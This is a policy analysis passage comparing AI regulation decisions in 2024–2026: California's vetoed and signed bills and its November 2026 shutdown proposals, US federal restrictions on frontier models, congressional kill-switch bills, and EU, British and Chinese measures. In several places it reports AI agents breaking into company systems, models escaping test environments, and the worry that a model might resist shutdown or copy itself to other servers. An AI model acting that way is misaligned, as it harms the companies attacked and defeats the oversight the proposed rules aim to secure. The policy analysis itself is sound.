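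None of the AI studies described here randomly varied what officials learned, who told them or what they stood to gain politically, so they provide almost no evidence about whether a briefing, a demonstration or an incident changes an official's mind, or why. The Brazilian results give some reason to expect a briefing could have an effect, but they come from an easier policy with better evidence behind it.

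An experiment could vary whether legislators see an AI test result, who it comes from, and whether they know their voters' opinions. Researchers could show legislators the same result, randomly attribute it to a company or a government institute, and give half of them a poll of their own voters. A control group would get no test result. The researchers could then record who asked for more information or sponsored a bill.

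If 32 per cent of legislators would act without seeing the result, the researchers would need about 730 participants, half of them shown the result, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point rise. The US Congress has only 535 voting members, most of whom would probably decline to take part. State legislatures have more than 7,000 members, many of whom are already considering AI bills.

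## What governments decided between 2024 and 2026

Governments have seen much the same evidence about AI and made very different decisions. Britain, China and the European Union all backed the February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, but the United States did not, according to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised*. The split is fairly recent. In 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the EU was adapting its AI Act to cover generative models, governments were gathering for a safety summit, and OpenAI was calling for licences for powerful models. By 2026 the US government was opposing state laws on frontier AI because it feared overregulation would hold back development.

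California is the most useful case because the same governor considered some of the same measures in 2024 and 2026 and came to different conclusions.

### California's change of mind

California's SB 1047 would have made the largest developers undergo outside safety audits, build a "kill switch" to shut down their models, and face clearer liability for harm. The legislature passed it, although critics feared it would stifle innovation and crush open-source AI. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public", according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how they were used, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. He also wanted rules based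 on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading.

The experts he then asked for advice included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and prominent opponent of SB 1047, so nobody could easily dismiss the group as supporters of the bill. In June 2025 they reported that capabilities had advanced rapidly since the veto. OpenAI's o3 had reportedly outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on an important test, and Anthropic had said its newest models might help terrorists make biological weapons. The experts warned that the chance to set up effective governance "may not remain open indefinitely".

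California Governor Newsom had other reasons to welcome the report. His office's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025) presented it as an answer to a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws and noted that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies were in California. Broadband Breakfast reports that the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium two weeks later.

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which he said would protect communities while letting the AI industry thrive. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as a compromise that gave the state transparency instead of control. The law required companies to publish safety frameworks, but to report incidents only if they involved death, injury or a catastrophic risk that had already materialised. It was much milder than the bill he had vetoed, although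 his own experts had told him that the danger had grown since then.

A year later, in September 2026, Newsom went further and signed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. Both bills had been before the legislature since 2025, so the summer's break-ins by AI agents can't have prompted them. But he cited the break-ins among his reasons for an executive order on 18 September, which gave state agencies until 16 November to advise on a kill switch, on-site auditors and wider incident reporting. He also said it should "alarm every American" that President Trump had described calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy".

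The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that often criticises technology laws, welcomed the order as a way to start a thoughtful conversation (Alajaji, Noble and colleagues (2026), in *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI*). The order itself didn't require a kill switch. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, it set an accelerated timetable, telling officials to publish criteria for the independent assessors by May 2027 and finish the main work on the register by December 2027. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow four- to twelvefold before the register is ready.

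### What the November report proposes

On 18 November California released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, written by its Government Operations Agency with advice from four outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the governor, cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments, along with companies' use of AI to build new AI.

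The strongest proposal is the emergency shutdown order, which would let state officials halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate every case afterwards.

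Companies would be responsible first for containing a dangerous system, and the state would step in only if they failed or refused. Companies would prepare plans with their cloud providers to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent specialists would test these shutdown plans regularly, partly to check that a model couldn't resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

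The state would also license auditors and could revoke the licences of any that lost their independence or expertise. CalMatters reports that a METR staff member told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they keep getting work. The November report therefore suggests that state officials might assign auditors to companies. This would remove some of the pressure, though an auditor might still hope for a job at a company it had audited.

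Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent. The shorter deadline would have made no difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI disclosed its agents' role the day after it found out. It would matter more for incidents that companies discover but don't disclose, provided the state also widens the definition of a reportable incident.

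The last major proposal addresses recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could cap that work if it posed a catastrophic risk. Disclosure could start soon, but a cap needs a unit of measurement. Nobody has agreed on one, because computing power spent on automated research could make models safer as well as more capable.

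None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Anthropic said it was encouraged by the report's treatment of independent evaluation. Its spokesman, Tino Cuéllar, had helped lead the 2025 expert group before joining the company.

### The case against the California plan

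An official who shuts down a harmless model can do serious damage before a judge hears the case. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous model left running does $500 million of damage a day, while shutting down a harmless one costs its users $25 million a day. Shutting a model down before the hearing is then better on average if the chance that it is dangerous is above about 5 per cent. The length of the court case doesn't affect this threshold, because both losses grow by the day. "Compelling evidence" presumably means much more than a 5 per cent chance, so the proposed standard already looks cautious about shutdowns, unless the shutdown would cut off hospitals or power companies that depend on the model.

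Anthropic has proposed nearly the opposite procedure for the federal government. Under its draft bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could halt a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable, imminent and serious enough to cause over $1 billion in damage or to kill or badly injure more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill omits automated AI research, which Amodei's June essay had included among the grounds for blocking a model.

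Baker Botts notes that none of the disclosed incidents caused harm on that scale. The power might still have been useful, because the test concerns foreseeable risk, not past damage. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so asking one first might do little harm in most emergencies. It would do more harm in an attack that spreads as fast as the Morris worm did.

A shutdown requirement is harder to apply to open-weight models. The November report acknowledges that a model already running on outside servers is difficult to disable, but it also recommends that developers of large systems demonstrate that they can shut their models down. No developer can do this for weights it has published, so the recommendation, taken literally, would ban large open-weight models. The final version of SB 1047 avoided this by applying the shutdown requirement only to copies under the developer's control.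 A new bill will probably need a similar exception, but the requirement would then not cover the models that are hardest to recall.

Technology companies also complain about having to follow different rules in different states. This objection is stronger for audits and reports than for shutdowns, because a company that has built a reliable way to stop its model can stop it whichever government gives the order. But two governments might disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and if either can order a shutdown, the more cautious one decides for everybody.

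Finally, the plan covers only catastrophic risks, not discrimination, job losses or harm to children's mental health, although officials have better evidence for some of these. But licensed auditors could later test for other harms too, according to the report.

### Washington and access to Mythos

At the start of 2026, US federal policy was to regulate AI as little as possible. The Trump administration had revoked a Biden-era order that made developers notify the government when they trained very large models. On 20 March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

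In April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help. It shared the model with about 50 organisations so they could repair their software. A company therefore decided who should have one of the most powerful hacking tools in the world, and the government had no specific law under which to review that decision.

The administration soon took more interest in testing models itself. Tech Policy Press objected that government vetting wouldn't solve the safety problem if the only people able to audit AI systems worked for the companies under review. It compared AI with medicine, where companies must run clinical trials under rules set by a regulator. By early June the White House had also issued an executive order on AI security, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

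Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Twelve weeks after asking for minimal regulation, the administration had restricted a frontier model more tightly than any state law did. It lifted the controls less than three weeks later. The break-in at Hugging Face had not yet happened, so officials most likely imposed them because they had become worried about what the models could do. But the administration had been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use since March, so hostility towards the company may have played a part. The request to limit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June suggests that hostility wasn't the whole explanation.

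### The accord and the race with China

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company could leave at any time, perhaps when following the accord became expensive. Anthropic's own voluntary policy had already shown this weakness.

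Two weeks earlier, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute had written to the Senate asking for binding standards and compulsory independent audits. It argued that companies decide how much to reveal when disclosure is voluntary (Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)). The accord nominally met the request for outside auditors but did not make them compulsory.

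Trump's main argument against stronger rules is that slowing down would let China win. If advanced AI brings a large military advantage, a government that gives up its lead takes a real risk. But how much a rule reduces the lead depends on what the rule does. If every new model has to spend two months in testing before release while the company keeps working on the next one, each release comes two months late, but the delay never grows. A rule that slows research itself by a tenth sets progress back about 1.2 months every year, or six months after five years. Incident reports hardly slow anything. The China argument is therefore reasonable against a long pause or a strict cap on automated research, but weak against most of what SB 53 requires.

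The administration's own decisions also fit the argument poorly. It approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by May. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks China may also be stealing the weights of American models. If he is right, faster American research speeds up China's too, and better security would protect the American lead more than going without safety rules does. China also regulates AI. Since 2023 it has required public chatbots that can influence opinion to pass a security assessment, though the assessments largely concern political content.

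### Competing federal bills

Congress had several proposals by the end of November, and most of them included an emergency power like California's.

The FRONTIER Act began as a nearly 300-page draft called the Great American AI Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Obernolte said he wanted to protect the public without undermining American innovation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). They introduced a shorter version on 23 July. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The developer could then demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, followed by review in a federal court in Washington. Breaking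 an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

According to that summary, this procedure would also be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It would prevent another improvised order like June's only if officials gave catastrophic risk as their reason, and they could still cite exports or espionage instead.

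On the same day, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would give shutdown powers to the Homeland Security Department, which would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence (Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)). Lieu cited OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier and the White House's restrictions on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. He wanted the government to have clear authority and a proper process for decisions it was already making.

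*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, create a power to block unsafe models and override state laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, pause some advanced AI development and punish reckless violations with up to 20 years in prison. That bill remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

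Two proposals from 19 November show how far the House discussion had moved towards the states. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act so that stronger state laws would survive, and added disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and a targeted emergency power. Jacobs justified the bill by saying that models now "break out of test environments and hack other companies’ systems" (Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Her group has published only an outline so far, and many of the difficult choices will depend on the bill's wording.

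### What the new Congress could pass

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate in November. If they all supported an AI bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin names three Republican senators who have already led on AI, so ending a filibuster seems achievable, but overriding a veto would be much harder.

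Some measures could become law anyway. Wiblin thinks whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches might attract very large majorities, and Congress can attach provisions to budget and defence bills that a president is reluctant to veto. Congress can also hold hearings and make company staff testify under oath without the president's signature. Hearings would be a good start for legislators who think they lack evidence, because they can ask directly how much computing power a company uses and which test results it hasn't published.

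Republicans have until 3 January to act while they still control the House. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte hopes to pass a bill from the summer that would give the federal testing centre, CAISI, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. That is more than the $84 million the Institute for Progress recommended. Democrats may prefer to wait for a bill of their own.

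Voters clearly want something done, but it is less clear what. In one exit poll, 56 per cent said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)). Because the poll question combined AI and data centres, someone worried about electricity bills could give the same answer as someone worried about rogue agents.

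Wiblin cites unnamed polls in which four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Sixty-seven per cent think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2 per cent too slowly. Almost 80 per cent of Republicans support the rules, so Trump's position doesn't simply reflect his voters' views. But people give up nothing by supporting safety rules in a poll, and Wiblin ranks AI as only the fourth or fifth most important issue behind the result. He expects that only another shock, at least as alarming as the Hugging Face attack, will change Trump's mind or produce enough votes to override him.

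### Europe, Britain and China

In the summer of 2026, the EU delayed one part of its AI Act and started enforcing another. Most of the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and lending decisions, were due to apply on 2 August. Six days before that, an amending law postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The European Commission had proposed the delay in 2025, mainly because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. The amending law also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026.

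On 2 August the Commission also gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which had applied to new models for a year. It can demand documents, test models, fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. California is still proposing some of these powers.

The number and resources of the companies affected explain this choice better than the strength of the evidence does. Researchers have documented discrimination by hiring software for years, whereas the most severe risks from general-purpose models remain disputed. But the high-risk rules affect thousands of employers, banks and software firms, while the rules for the most powerful models affect only a handful of companies that can afford to comply. The postponement is legally easy to reverse, but people rejected by a biased system in 2027 may never learn why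 they were rejected.

Britain has legislated less on AI than most governments, though it has gathered more evidence. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed a bill, partly to align with the Trump administration. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive law and a single regulator. Companies submit their models to AISI for testing voluntarily. This has worked well so far, but a company that expects embarrassing results has the most reason to refuse.

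China's recent rules concentrate on how people use AI. Its rules on chatbots that imitate human companions took effect in July, according to the South China Morning Post. In September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, so the two governments may have different agendas for it. The Institute for Progress proposes using the talks to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in capability and to prepare ways of checking compliance. The dialogue is a sensible first step because talks require little of either side and either can stop. It also weakens the argument that a country that slows down must lose, since an agreement that both sides could verify would slow both.

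### Capability, incidents or politics

Capability best explains the American restrictions on access, which came about two months after Mythos Preview's abilities emerged and before the summer's most prominent incident. Capability explains much less about legislation. California's experts reported a large rise in capability in 2025, and the governor responded with a transparency law.

Incidents mostly explain the timing of the stronger proposals. Members of Congress introduced two bills within days of OpenAI's disclosure, although the FRONTIER Act already existed as a draft. Newsom returned to the idea of a kill switch two months later. But incidents were neither necessary nor sufficient for legislation. New York and Illinois passed frontier AI bills before July, and Britain still had no such bill in September.

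Politics seems to explain most of the differences between governments. California's legislature was ready to require a kill switch in 2024, before any AI agent had broken into a company. Governor Newsom, who holds the veto, was the one who changed position. He had seen new evidence by 2026, but he was also preparing a likely run for president against an unpopular federal policy, and both gave him reason to change. Federal law also depends mainly on what the president will sign. Better tests might change some minds, but Sacramento, London and Washington will probably keep passing different laws in response to the same results.

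| Decision or proposal | Evidence cited | Cost feared | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047, 2024 | Too little analysis of where the technology was heading | Lost innovation; false security | Yes, but the state lost two years of audits |
| SB 53, 2025 | The expert report's account of rising capability | Burdens on California's AI industry | Yes |
| California's November 2026 proposals, not law | Escapes from tests; automated AI research | Wrongful shutdowns; conflicting rules | Orders mostly; lost service and research time no |
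| US limits on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Possible security risks | Misuse if access stayed open | Yes, apart from the weeks of lost access |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Warnings from AI companies and the summer's incidents | Losing a race with China | Yes, at any time |
| Revised FRONTIER Act and SAFE AI Act, not law | Break-ins by AI agents | Catastrophe; weaker state protection | Mostly, by a new law |
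| EU delay of high-risk duties | Unfinished technical standards | Compliance costs without clear rules | The law yes; harm to individuals often no |
| EU enforcement for general-purpose models | Systemic risks from the most capable models | Unchecked risks across the EU | Mostly |
| No British frontier bill by September 2026 | None specific to the delay | Falling out of step with Washington | Yes, but a law would take time |
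| US–China dialogue | Shared concern about AI incidents | A crisis through misunderstanding | Yes |
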